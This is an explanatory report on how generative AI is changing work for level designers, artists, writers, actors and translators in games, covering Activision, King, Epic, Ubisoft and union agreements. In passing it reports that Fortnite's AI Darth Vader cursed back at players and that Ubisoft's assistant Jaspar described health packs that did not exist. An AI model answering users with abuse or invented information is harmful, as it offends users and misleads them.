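But King earns money from people who keep playing, and the 2024 talk ended with "retention always wins". A designer may be right that a level has lost its charm, but King has little financial reason to pay for that opinion unless players notice and leave. Steve Collins, then King's chief technology officer, argued in mobilegamer.biz's *How King is using AI to make Candy Crush Saga even stickier* that players who feel exploited soon stop playing. If so, that kind of harm would also show up in retention figures, except among players who feel exploited but stay.

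King replaced scores that proved misleading. It switched from short-term sales to retention as a measure, and it stopped treating every player who quit as evidence of a bad level. These corrections took human judgement, but data specialists supplied it, and they had to do so only once for the whole game, whereas level designers had been using their judgement on every board.

Comparing retention across versions of existing levels also can't show that players want something the game doesn't have, and missing that can cost King money. The square match was already standard in rival games when King added it, and Ryott told mobilegamer.biz that King learned from player research that people had come to expect it. User researchers were among the staff whose jobs King put at risk in 2025.

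## Concept artists and AI-made pictures in Call of Duty

King's tools could try thousands of versions of a level and keep the one with the best score. Pictures have no such score, but companies began using AI to make them early on, and some of the first reports of lost work came from Chinese illustrators. In April 2023 the news site Rest of World interviewed a freelancer who used to earn several hundred dollars for each game poster. Her orders had stopped that February, and clients now offered her about a tenth of her old fee to correct the lighting and skin tones in AI-generated pictures. A recruiter in Hangzhou estimated that illustration jobs had fallen by 70% in a year, but also blamed regulation and a weak economy.

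An illustrator at a studio in Chongqing told the site that two people could do the work of ten. At that rate, the amount of work would have to grow fivefold to keep the same number of illustrators employed. Without any growth, the studio could have managed with three of its 15 character illustrators, but it had dismissed only five. It may have had more work than before, or the tools of early 2023 may have been less useful than the illustrator feared.

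Chinese studios kept adopting AI. Fortune reported that summer that one studio, Gala Sports, was making managers study machine learning and offering employees $7,000 bounties. In November 2023 a Beijing court ruled that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with an image generator, because he had chosen the prompts and settings. Chinese companies therefore have less reason than American ones to pay a person to draw a valuable character. Tencent, China's largest game company, later released Hunyuan3D, a family of models that turn a picture into a textured 3D object, which extended AI tools from the illustrator's job to the modeller's.

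### From concept art to a $15 outfit

Activision, the publisher of the military shooter series *Call of Duty*, also started using image generators in 2023. Most public information about this comes from a 2024 Wired report by Brian Merchant, based partly on accounts from anonymous artists. According to 80 Level's summary of the report, Activision's chief technology officer wrote to staff in spring 2023 that AI held "a ton of promise". The company then approved the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for concept art. It assured artists that AI would not replace them or produce finished pictures.

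By the end of that year, according to an artist Wired called Noah, Activision was selling an AI-generated item for *Modern Warfare 3*. The item, Yokai's Wrath, was a demon-themed outfit for the player's soldier and cost about $15. PC Gamer noted in *Bleak report alleges that Activision already has an AI-generated cosmetic* that the demon mask on the loading screen sold with the outfit looked different from the mask the soldier wears. AI may therefore have made only the flat picture and not the 3D outfit. In Insider Gaming's *Activision Reportedly Used AI-Generated Skins to Sell in Call of Duty*, a former employee backed Wired's timeline and remembered managers boasting about Midjourney at a staff meeting.

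Noah also said that the company had laid off many 2D artists and forced the rest to use AI. Covering the same report, PC Gamer attributes the remark about layoffs to Noah and dates the layoffs to 2023, while TechSpot attributes it to a second source and connects it with the nearly 2,000 job cuts that Microsoft announced in January 2024. Microsoft did not break those cuts down by profession. It had bought Activision and King three months earlier, and companies often cut staff after a merger, so AI may not have been the main reason.

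The artists who stayed could not keep up with their deadlines, and Activision sent almost all of the 3D art to outside contractors, according to Noah. AI probably took over some of the sketches and flat pictures while the demand for 3D art continued, since a company would be unlikely to run short of artists if AI had already replaced them. Another veteran artist, whom Wired called Violet, expected an art director to give instructions to an AI, get something "good enough, really fast", and have a few artists clean it up.

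### The pictures that players noticed

*Black Ops 6*, the 2024 game, had a loading screen showing a zombie Santa Claus with six fingers. By early 2025, the series' Steam page said, "Our team uses generative AI tools to help develop some in game assets." Steam had required such statements since January 2024. Video Games Chronicle's *Call of Duty’s Steam page confirms generative AI use* suggests that players noticed the statement only when SteamDB, a site that tracks the store, began listing games with AI disclosures. Some AI use may therefore have gone unnoticed even though the company had disclosed it.

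When *Black Ops 7* came out in November 2025, complaints about AI-made pictures centred on calling cards, the small banners that players attach to their profiles. Many looked like the AI-generated imitations of Studio Ghibli's animated films that people had been making all year. PCGamesN reports that players earned the cards by completing challenges in the new co-operative campaign. Push Square (2025) reports that one picture seemed to show a hand with six fingers, and that players also suspected AI had been used to make the Prestige emblems, coveted rewards for long play.

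Activision repeated the sentence from Steam and told PC Gamer that it used various digital tools, including AI, on *Call of Duty*, and that talented people led the creative process. It did not say whether AI had made the calling cards, and the sentence on Steam does not identify the pictures, their number or the tools used. PC Gamer thought the calling cards were probably AI-generated, and their style makes that likely.

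People used to draw these cards, but not always with much care. TheSixthAxis' *Activision doesn’t deny Black Ops 7 “AI Slop” accusations* points out that *Black Ops 3* (2015) was full of derivative ones, including a set based on Conan the Barbarian and others that resembled panels from the comic *Watchmen*. Hardly anyone buys a shooter for its cards, so mediocre pictures are good enough, and publishers can easily save money on them.

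The same argument came up again before *Modern Warfare 4*. On 18 August 2026, the official account posted a picture of a soldier with a warped gun, then deleted it. According to 3DM's *《使命召唤：现代战争4》官方误发内部图！玩家质疑AI生成怒喷* (2026), Activision called it a temporary picture from a marketing style guide and did not mention AI. Four days later, people who had pre-ordered the game could try it. *『Call of Duty』* (ずんこ。, 2026), a report for a Japanese games site, relays suspicions about artwork on a truck and a capsule-toy machine. The new game's Steam page had much the same disclosure. Some players wanted Activision to pay human artists, while others said pictures on a truck made no difference to a shooting game.

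### What AI does in each kind of game art

These flat pictures are a small part of a game's art. For a demon mask, a concept artist sketches perhaps 20 versions and the art director picks one. A 2D artist paints it for the menu and loading screen. After the modelling, a rigger gives the character who wears the mask a digital skeleton, which an animator then moves. A technical artist makes everything display correctly without slowing the game down.

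| Task | What tools can do in 2026 | What people still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory sketches | Produce dozens of variations from a description or a rough drawing | Straps and joints that could not work; designs that look like everyone else's |
| Small 2D images | Produce a nearly finished icon, banner or loading screen | Hands, lettering, and details that differ from the 3D version |
| Textures | Generate a surface, such as rust or leather, and apply it to a model | Visible seams, repeated patterns, shadows painted into the surface |
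| 3D models | Build a textured object from a picture in minutes | Wasteful or tangled geometry, merged parts, the side the picture did not show |
| Rigging | Place a skeleton in a human figure and attach the surface to it | Shoulders, fingers, loose clothing, unusual creatures |
| Animation | Take movements from ordinary video or fill in the frames between poses | Sliding feet, hands that miss the weapon, timing that does not suit the game |
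| Technical art | Write the scripts and the programs that draw materials | Faults and slowdowns that appear only in a full scene |
| Art direction | Suggest a style and flag pictures that depart from it | The choice of style, and exceptions to it |

Sketches need the least correction because they never appear in the game. If a generated sketch shows a hand with six fingers, the 3D artist models five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI speeds up half of a concept artist's hours tenfold and that checking adds 5% of the original time. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.6 of the original hours, so the break-even growth is 1.67. If a modeller gets the same speedup but checking and repairs add 30%, the work takes 0.85 of the original hours, and the break-even growth is only 1.18.

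Repairing AI-made pictures can cost more than the tool saves. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) says that a teenager with an ordinary graphics card can now produce work with surface quality in the same range as a full studio's in 2020. But it also quotes Charles Cecil, whose studio makes the *Broken Sword* adventure games, calling AI "an expensive mistake". Surface quality matters most in a banner, which players see only from the front, while a character model also has to bend, look right from behind and run at 60 frames a second.

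This protection for 3D artists may be temporary. A program can count a model's polygons, search a texture for seams and measure how far an animated foot slides, so an AI agent can find and fix many of these faults without human help. The contractors who took over Activision's 3D art could therefore lose much of their correction work. It is much harder to measure whether a mask is frightening, so the art director still has to choose one.

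Concept artists also work out details the modeller needs, such as how a mask fastens at the back and which parts are metal. When a generated picture leaves these out, the modeller has to invent them, so some of the hours saved on concept art are spent on modelling instead. Activision has posted job advertisements asking for skills in generative AI, according to Windows Central's *Activision is forced to confirm the use of AI*.

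### What half a million Steam reviews show

If players refused to accept AI art, publishers might keep artists even for tasks that AI does well. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, looked for signs of such refusal in 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. The share of new releases that disclose AI-generated content was at most 0.7% a year up to 2023, then rose to 5.6% in 2024 and 10.3% in 2025.

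The study compares 5,970 games with AI disclosures to 5,186 games that players have tagged "procedural generation", an older technique that uses a designer's rules to build content, such as a new dungeon layout each time. For each review, the researchers recorded whether the player recommended the game, and a language model classified the text as positive or negative. The text was positive in 69% of reviews of procedural games and 53% of reviews of AI games. The gap in recommendations was similar but varied a great deal between kinds of game.

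| Reviews of | Procedural games recommended | AI games recommended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games sold early | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| Action games | 87.8% | 60.3% | 27.5 |
| Simulation games | 75.4% | 73.8% | 1.6 |

For paid games, the gap is less than half the headline figure. The figure for free games is also uncertain, because games listed as free-to-play do slightly better with AI than without it in the study's breakdown by genre. Bazzaz and Cooper still found that the odds of a recommendation were 37% lower for AI games after allowing for price, early release and playing time. That would lower a recommendation rate of 87% to about 81%.

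This doesn't show that AI caused the difference. The paid AI games cost $10.23 on average and the procedural ones $14.70, so the AI games probably had smaller budgets, and some would have been poor even with human art. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mention AI, and just 49.5% of those recommend the game. Excluding them raises the recommendation rate for AI games only to about 69.3%, so nearly all of the 17.9-point gap remains. Either most of the gap comes from other weaknesses in the games, or many players dislike the results of AI without naming it as the cause.

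Three coders sorted 600 reviews that mention AI to learn what bothers people. The researchers deliberately chose mostly negative reviews, so the sample can't show how common each opinion is. Many reviewers took AI pictures as a sign that the developer had not cared, and some then began to suspect AI in work that people might have made. Others enjoyed a game but refused to recommend it out of support for artists. A few instead complained that a developer had left bad translations in a game when AI could have fixed them.

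Reviews also leave out everyone who saw the disclosure and didn't buy the game, so the study measures disapproval only among people who tried the games. A publisher deciding whether to hire an artist will care more about sales.

### Whether the complaints cost Activision money

*Black Ops 7* sold badly for a *Call of Duty* game. Its launch sales in Europe were more than 60% below those of *Black Ops 6* according to Video Games Chronicle, or more than 50% below according to Windows Central, though it was still the best-selling game there that week. In the United States it finished 2025 in fifth place, the lowest for the series since 2008 (Video Games Chronicle).

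AI is only one of several possible reasons for the fall in sales. Two rival shooters, *Battlefield 6* and *Arc Raiders*, had just done very well, critics gave *Black Ops 7* middling scores, and many players hated its campaign. *Black Ops 6* also had pictures that were suspected to be AI-made, yet it sold more than twice as well. Subscribers to Microsoft's Game Pass could play either game without buying it, so the subscription alone doesn't explain the fall.

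*Modern Warfare 4*, released on 23 October 2026, makes AI look even less important. It had much the same disclosure as *Black Ops 7* and the same kind of dispute before release, yet it earned the highest review scores in the series, according to *Modern Warfare 4 Boosts Call Of Duty Players On Xbox* (Reid, 2026). *Weekly Steam Charts* (Kleffmann, 2026) found that it did much better on Steam than its predecessor. On Xbox, where Game Pass no longer included the new game at launch, it was reportedly down 32% (Windows Central, *Is $70 Call of Duty a tougher sell without Game Pass?*). It topped the American chart for October but missed the top ten for the year so far, which was a first for the series. *Modern Warfare 4 Breaks an Unwanted Call of Duty Record* (Hales, 2026) suggests that Game Pass and the approach of *Grand Theft Auto VI* might explain this.

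These figures don't rule out a small boycott, which would be enough to wipe out the savings from using AI for calling cards. Suppose a game needs 300 calling cards, and AI cuts the work on each from two days to half a day. At $500 a day, the publisher saves $225,000, about what two artists cost for a year. If the publisher keeps $45 from each copy sold, losing 5,000 sales would cancel that saving, which is one buyer in 2,000 for a game that sells ten million copies.

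Activision could hardly detect such a loss when sales swing by half from one year to the next, so it would have to guess. A cautious publisher might decide that avoiding a week of bad publicity is worth two salaries. Activision evidently has not, since it kept the disclosure for the next game.

The same reasoning gives 3D artists much less protection. If AI saved $20 million on models and animation, the game would have to lose about 440,000 sales to cancel the saving. Players would also find the AI work harder to spot, because a generated crate with cleaned-up geometry looks like any other crate. Anger about calling cards might therefore save the jobs of the few artists who make them but leave the larger modeling and animation teams exposed.

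*Anno 117: Pax Romana*, a city-building game from Ubisoft, came out in the same week as *Black Ops 7* and had a similar dispute over a loading screen that showed malformed guests at a Roman banquet. Ubisoft said the picture was a placeholder that its checks had missed, and replaced it. The game ranked second in Europe that week, behind *Black Ops 7*. The complaints did not stop the company from using AI earlier in the process, where it said its artists used the tools for prototypes and exploration.

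### AI use that players never see

Placeholders also caused trouble for *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a French role-playing game from 2025. Its studio, Sandfall Interactive, released the game with some AI-generated textures and removed them within days. That December the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, because its rules forbid generative AI anywhere in development and Sandfall had stated when entering that it had used none. The withdrawal embarrassed the studio but is unlikely to have cost it many sales, since the game had by then sold more than five million copies and won the top prize at the larger Game Awards.

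Few organisations have a rule that strict. In January 2026 Steam narrowed its disclosure requirement to AI content that ships with the game, which excludes tools used during development. A studio can now generate every exploratory sketch with AI, have people build the final models from the sketches, and disclose nothing. Players' resistance therefore has the least effect on exploratory sketching, which is also where AI needs the least correction.

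Companies also have an incentive to keep quiet about using AI. Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI for a task. Trust fell further when a third party revealed it. A studio that expects to get caught is therefore better off admitting it, but one that used AI only for sketches will probably never get caught. In Bazzaz and Cooper's own earlier experiment, players could barely tell AI-made levels from human-made ones, and rated the levels they believed to be AI-made as less fun.

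Larian Studios, the Belgian maker of *Baldur's Gate 3*, is an exception. In December 2025 its head, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that the studio used generative AI to explore ideas and develop concept art for its next game, *Divinity*, but that the finished game would contain nothing made by AI. Many players and artists objected. Vincke replied that Larian employed 23 concept artists and was hiring more, so its concept team had not yet shrunk while it was using AI. In January 2026 he announced that the studio would stop using generative AI in concept art, so that nobody could question where the art came from.

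So protest can change work that players never see, at least at a studio that depends on its fans' goodwill and doesn't need the savings. But Larian's critics knew about the sketches only because Vincke mentioned them in an interview. Activision's use of Midjourney for concept art became public about a year after the company approved it, because artists talked to a reporter.

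## Writers and actors when characters speak generated lines

A generated line of dialogue can reach players before anyone at the studio has read it. On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added the *Star Wars* villain Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, its free-to-play shooter, as a character players could talk to. They could recruit him to their team, press a button and ask him about the Force or how to survive the end of the match. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), the feature used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the conversation and an ElevenLabs model for James Earl Jones's voice.

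### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Jones, who voiced Vader in the films, had died the year before. Carcasole reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that Jones had signed a deal with another voice company, Respeecher, allowing the use of his archived recordings. His family approved the *Fortnite* version and said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the character. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, worked on the feature with Epic, so at least one rights holder was willing to allow AI for a famous character. Children under 13 needed a parent's permission, and players could report anything Vader said.

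Fortnite's AI Darth Vader was swearing within hours of its release. When one player cursed at him, he cursed back in James Earl Jones's voice, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Epic told a reporter that it had fixed the problem within 30 minutes (GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*). A recorded curse would have reached players only if someone had written it, an actor had read it and the testers had missed it. But a bad recorded line takes longer to replace, because the actor has to come back to the studio.

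Three days after the launch, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes. The *Charge Against Employer* (2025) alleges that Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary bound by a union contract, replaced union members' work with AI voices without notice or bargaining. The law firm Proskauer (2025) observed that the dispute was about the process, not the technology itself.

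SAG-AFTRA did not object to the family's decision. In a statement, the union welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital copies of their voices, but it also wanted to protect the actors who had imitated Vader in earlier games, who get nothing from the estate's consent. No actor could have answered every player in person, so most of the generated conversation replaced nobody. But a scripted Vader might have needed an afternoon of recording, and an imitator may have lost that work.

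In April 2026 Epic gave the same kind of technology to people who build their own games, called islands, inside *Fortnite*. They no longer have to write a dialogue tree, a branching set of lines and replies. Instead, they describe a character in a few prompts and choose a voice, according to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026). Epic's rules forbid characters who give medical advice or play a romantic partner.

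Builders have been able to publish islands with LLM conversations since 30 July. Epic also supplied ready-made voices and personalities for 36 *Fortnite* characters, based on performances by consenting independent professional actors, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). Talks with the actors who had voiced characters in the main game, and with their unions, were to come next. Most island builders could not have afforded an actor, so some of this work would not otherwise have existed. But the recordings can now be used to generate speech for any number of islands without another session.

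### How a character produces a reply

In November 2025 Ubisoft, the French publisher of *Assassin's Creed*, announced *Teammates*, a short experimental shooter in which the player searches an enemy base for five missing people. Two robots, Sofia and Pablo, accompany the player and obey spoken orders, and an assistant called Jaspar answers questions and changes the settings. A few hundred players have tried the game, and Ubisoft has since turned the team behind it into a subsidiary, Motherbrain.

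A character's reply takes six steps. The models named here are from the version described in Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026).

1. A writer describes the character's past, personality and way of talking. This description becomes part of the prompt, the text that the language model works from.
2. The game adds what has happened so far and what is nearby, for example that a guard is standing next to a red truck. Together with everything else the character needs to know, this took more than 10,000 tokens in *Teammates*.
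3. The player speaks, and a speech-recognition model from Nvidia turns the words into text.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generates the reply. If the player has given an order, it also generates a command such as "take cover", which ordinary game code carries out.
5. Filters look for abuse and for things the character should not say.
6. A voice model from ElevenLabs speaks the reply.

This process originally took more than three seconds, a long delay during a gunfight. Ubisoft reduced it to 1.5 seconds by using faster models, cutting the prompt by 30% and starting each action and sentence before the model has finished generating the rest. Starting early makes filtering harder, because a filter that checks whole sentences has to wait for each one to end.

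A recorded line costs nothing to replay, whereas a model on a remote server costs money for every reply. If each reply cost a fifth of a cent and a million players each heard 1,000 replies, the total would be $2 million, enough to hire many actors. Ubisoft has also run smaller models on the player's own machine, which avoids the server bill, but the setup used two of the most powerful consumer graphics cards.

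### What Ubisoft's writers supply

Virginie Mosser, the narrative director of *Teammates*, still writes the plot and the personalities. But she told Ubisoft (2025) that instead of fixed lines, the writers build "fences" within which the characters improvise. Scullion (2025) writes in *First-person report* that Mosser gave the characters Sofia and Pablo each a character sheet like those in *Dungeons & Dragons*, with a backstory, likes and dislikes, and then wrote many hundreds of lines of sample dialogue for them.

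The first protection against a repeat of Vader's swearing is the character sheet, which gives Pablo his beliefs. Mosser decides in advance how a character will react to an offensive subject. The plot helps because a soldier on a mission has a reason not to discuss anything else. There are also technical filters, and the designers try to make provocation boring by giving the player no points for it.

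A character can still give a wrong answer politely and in character. *Teammates* has no healing, but when someone asked Jaspar how to heal, he gave directions to health packs that did not exist, according to GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025). He also failed to read graffiti on a wall. The language model works from text, so Ubisoft's developers had to describe every object in the world, down to a tree or a broken car, and the characters were unaware of anything they left out. This added thousands of words of writing. The work may not last, because models can now describe pictures, and Ubisoft was already considering using them for this.

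The model's own contribution is clearest in small exchanges. When Scullion stood on a pressure pad and asked Sofia which door it opened, she replied that the wires ran down the side of the building to the door directly underneath. In an ordinary game, somebody would have had to foresee that question, write the hint and have an actor record it. GamesBeat's reporter, whose travel Ubisoft paid for, heard no line twice in more than an hour. Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates* found the characters mostly too talkative.

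Mosser told the news agency AFP that she had at first feared "AI will replace me" but that her doubts had gone (The Express Tribune (2025)). Her experience is good evidence about narrative directors, who decide what the characters are like, but much weaker evidence about the junior writers who used to write many versions of routine lines, such as Pablo saying that he is reloading.

### Writing tasks that shrink and grow

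Studios can also use a language model before release and have people edit its output. Ubisoft, for example, introduced Ghostwriter in 2023 to write first drafts of in-game dialogue. The table covers both uses.

| Writing task | What a model can take over | What is left for writers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental lines, such as a guard's greeting | Nearly all of them, as drafts or during play | Sample lines that set the tone |
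| Item descriptions | First drafts from a list of names and properties | The few that contain a clue or a joke |
| Variants of a line | Rewording for another mood, weapon or player | Throwing out the ones that sound wrong |
| Character | Suggestions | More than before, since every trait has to be in writing |
| Plot | The talk between fixed events | The events, and making sure that every player learns what matters |
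| Rules of the world | Spotting contradictions | More than before, since the model needs facts that colleagues simply knew |
| Review | Flagging abuse and obvious mistakes | Reading conversations and finding the health packs that don't exist |

The tasks at the top of the table are low-prestige and involve a lot of text. A developer of the shooter *Arc Raiders* defended AI voices by saying that actors would go crazy reading so many lines, according to GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders had to use AI voices, dev insists*. That may be true, but reading dull lines is also paid work for actors.

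Generated dialogue could reduce actors' hours much more than writers'. In an invented example, a companion character has 5,000 lines. A writer who manages 20 an hour needs 250 hours, and an actor who records 100 an hour needs 50. With generated dialogue, the writer needs 125 hours: 40 for the character sheet, 25 for 500 sample lines and 60 for reviewing conversations. The actor needs two hours to record samples for the voice model.

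| | Hours before | Hours with generated dialogue | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 250 | 125 | 2 |
| Actor | 50 | 2 | 25 |

Studios might well order twice as many talking characters, since a shopkeeper who used to have three lines could now hold a conversation, but they are very unlikely to order 25 times as many. The writer's break-even growth depends mostly on how long review takes. If review took 185 hours instead of 60, the writer would save no time. If a second model did most of the reviewing, the break-even growth would approach 4.

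### What actors won in 2025

SAG-AFTRA went on strike against the big game companies in July 2024, and AI was the main obstacle to a settlement. In July 2025 its members approved a new Interactive Media Agreement by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025). The agreement runs until October 2028. Its AI rules concern digital replicas, which are generated versions of a particular performer's voice or appearance.

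An employer needs the performer's written consent for a digital replica, signed separately from the rest of the contract. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's summary, explains that the employer has to describe the planned use in reasonably specific terms, including whether the replica will talk live to players and whether it will use profanity or slurs. For most uses, an employer can't collect consent for future games when it first hires a performer. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

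A studio that generates lines before release pays for each line of about ten words. It pays more for live conversation, for which GamesBeat puts the minimum at 7.5 times scale, the union's basic rate. If that means 7.5 ordinary session fees, and a session lasts four hours, the actor in the example would earn 60% of the old pay for 4% of the old hours. A shopkeeper whose few lines used to fit into one session would cost 7.5 times as much. On these terms, a studio would save money by generating dialogue for the characters who talk most and still recording the minor ones.

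A studio could also use a synthetic voice that resembles no one in particular, which appears to need no consent. The agreement's consent rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, and Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) warns that the agreement doesn't define this clearly. The actors who play guards and passers-by are therefore the easiest to replace, because few players know their voices.

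The agreement also limits what a later strike could achieve. Once a live replica is in a game, a strike doesn't entitle the performer to withdraw consent, so the character keeps talking during the strike. Consent also normally remains valid after the performer's death (Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech*).

Actors outside the agreement may get much worse terms. On 23 October 2026 the British actors' union, Equity, warned its members about a game casting that offered a single fee for all rights to a performer's voice and likeness, permission to train a speech model and unlimited future use. Equity's *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (2026) points out that the publisher could use the AI voice in a sequel without paying anything more.

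### Why writers have less protection

The American agreement covers voice acting, motion capture and stunts, and its signatories include Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2025). It does not cover writing, and most game writers have no comparable contract. Writers who join a union can bargain, as King's Swedish staff did, but those employees won earlier notice of reorganisations, not a fee for generated work.

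Recognition is also a poor basis for protecting writers, because hardly anyone could tell who wrote the sample lines that shape how Sofia talks, whereas players can identify Jones after two words. The studio usually owns what its writers produce, so it can put their lines into a prompt, or train a model on them, without asking again. If writers had terms like the actors', Ubisoft would need a writer's consent before Sofia could improvise from that writer's sample lines, and would owe the writer a minimum fee for live conversation.

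The agreement sets a minimum price for generating an actor's voice but not for generating text. This gives studios that signed it a reason to have a model draft the dialogue and still hire an actor to read it, which keeps the actor's hours and cuts the writer's. Studios can do this even if the drafts are worse than a professional's, as long as editing them takes less time than writing from scratch.

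### Translators

Generating dialogue during play can remove the need for translation. There is no script to send to a translator, and a model that can write French can reply in French. The studio would still want a French speaker to test the character, but that is a smaller job than translating 5,000 lines.

Menus, quests and recorded scenes still need translating, and games make this difficult. The English word "Open" may be a command on a button or a notice on a shop door, and many languages need a different word for each. "You found the" may need a different article depending on whether the item is a sword or a shield. Translators often work from a spreadsheet and have to guess where each line appears. Missing context also causes many bad machine translations, but a model with access to the running game could check where a line appears, so this problem may not protect translators' jobs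 for long.

More languages would help some translators more than others. Suppose AI reduces the work on each language to 40% of the old hours, and a publisher that used to order four languages now orders twelve. Total work for translators rises 20%, from 4 units to 4.8. But the publisher still orders only one French translation, so the French translator loses 60% of the hours. The gains go to people who translate into languages the publisher used to skip, and a French translator can't simply start working in Thai.

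Few figures cover game translators alone. Broady and colleagues found that American translators' employment fell 9%, but that figure covers all industries. In a survey of 615 developers commissioned by Google Cloud, which sells AI to studios, nearly half mentioned benefits in a group of tasks that included localisation, which means translating and adapting a game (The European's *Most game developers now using AI in their workflows*). Translators can't count on players to defend them, since a few of the Steam reviewers who mentioned AI wanted more of it in translation.

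Actors who record translated dialogue have had a separate union contract since 2024. It includes an extra half of a session fee for reusing their recordings, but that fee doesn't cover new material made with a digital replica (SAG-AFTRA (2024)). The contract's pay terms don't apply to the script's translators.

### The survey in which narrative scored 1%

Outlook Respawn's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping the Gaming Industry and Developers* reports that only 1% of respondents saw value in AI for narrative design, the lowest score of any discipline, which seems to suggest that writers have little to fear. The figure comes from the 2026 speaker survey of gamescom dev, a conference for game developers. The survey's press release, which appears in Hartware's *gamescom dev speaker survey puts AI, smaller teams and leadership at the* (2026), gives only the two most popular answers and describes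 them as the areas where speakers saw the greatest value. The 1% may therefore be the share who chose narrative design as the area of greatest value, rather than the share who saw any value in it.

| Where AI has the greatest value | Share of speakers |
|---|---|
| Code and production | 34% |
| Prefer as little AI as possible | 30% |
| Management and administration | 12% |
| Quality assurance and testing | 7% |
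| Other areas | 7% |
| Art and animation | 4% |
| Localisation | 3% |
| Marketing and communication | 2% |
| Narrative design | 1% |

Exactly 100 people took part, so the 1% is one person. The shares add up to 100%, so each speaker apparently chose one answer. A speaker who found AI excellent for code and quite good for dialogue would have counted only under code. In the Google Cloud survey, 36% of developers reported using AI directly for level design, animation or dialogue writing. That figure combines three kinds of work, but it covers what people use AI for rather than where they think it is best.

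Many respondents may also have answered with what they hoped would happen. In a larger survey of 2,300 people in the industry, 63% of those in game design and narrative had an unfavourable view of generative AI, according to TechSpot (2026). Developers' dislike can slow a studio down, but the publisher decides what to pay for and may value a cheap item description that a writer finds worthless.

A job can therefore score low in this survey and still be highly exposed. Writers and translators are near the top of Tomlinson and colleagues' ranking, yet narrative and localisation are near the bottom of this one. Testing got only 7%, although Square Enix had set out to automate most of it.

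## Job cuts at Ubisoft and across the industry

Ubisoft announced Motherbrain, the AI subsidiary built from the *Teammates* team, in its half-year report of 19 November 2026. The company employed 15,500 people in September, about 1,100 fewer than six months earlier, according to Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026). *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain* (Kerr, 2026) reports that the company lost 5,200 employees, a quarter of the workforce, in four years. On the day of the half-year report, Ubisoft also confirmed another 166 job cuts in Montréal and Québec City.

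Many players criticised the combination of a new AI company and fresh layoffs. Ubisoft does not link the two.

### When the jobs disappeared

Ubisoft had been shrinking for years before it founded Motherbrain. The table combines headcounts from GamesMarket, Ubisoft (2026) and Gamereactor. The first two rows are approximate because they come from adding the reported reductions to later headcounts.

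| Date | Employees | Jobs lost per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | about 20,700 | |
| September 2024 | about 18,600 | 90 |
| September 2025 | 17,097 | 125 |
| March 2026 | 16,590 | 85 |
| September 2026 | 15,500 | 180 |

About two-fifths of the jobs had been lost by September 2024, when coding agents were still rare and image generators often drew hands wrong. AI can't explain much of those early losses. Jobs disappeared fastest in the summer of 2026, when the tools were far better, so the dates alone don't rule out AI as a cause of the later cuts.

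But that summer Ubisoft also closed whole studios. *Ubisoft Layoffs* (Aurum, 2026) lists the June closures of Winnipeg and Belgrade, which eliminated up to 380 jobs, or about a third of the six-month total. The company had cut 40 jobs in Toronto in February. It had also begun consultations on cutting 200 jobs at its French headquarters (Ubisoft, 2026). In October it let go of one in six employees in Germany. Closing a studio eliminates accountants' jobs as well as animators'. If AI were the main cause, Ubisoft would probably have kept more studios open and cut particular roles in each.

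### Cancelled games and falling income

In January 2026 Ubisoft announced a reorganisation, which it blamed on rising costs, strong competition among shooters and players buying fewer of the most expensive games (Ubisoft, 2026). It cancelled six games, including a remake of *Prince of Persia: The Sands of Time*, and delayed seven. By May the totals were seven cancelled and six delayed. The finance chief told reporters that some of the people working on the cancelled games would move to other big projects and "some may leave the company" (VGC's *Ubisoft details ‘major company reset’*).

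The November cuts had a similar explanation. In its statement, Ubisoft cited changing production needs. Gematsu's *Ubisoft lays off 166 staff at Montreal and Quebec studios* (2026) reports that a source told IGN the cuts affected people whose projects Ubisoft had cancelled or refocused, and others it could not place because fewer games were in production.

These explanations were partly for investors, who usually like to hear that AI is lowering costs. If AI had allowed Ubisoft to do without thousands of people, the company would have had a good reason to tell investors, even though a company may prefer not to mention AI to its staff or to players who dislike it.

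Ubisoft was under real financial pressure. In the year to March 2026, its net bookings (roughly, its sales) fell 17% to €1,525 million, and its operating loss was €1,045 million before some accounting adjustments. By Ubisoft's January estimate, the cancellations and delays accounted for about €650 million of that loss. That part was mostly for work its developers had already done, because a publisher normally spreads a game's cost over the time it sells but has to count the money already spent as a loss as soon as it cancels the game. But Ubisoft's operations also used €408 million in cash that year, which it could not have kept up for long.

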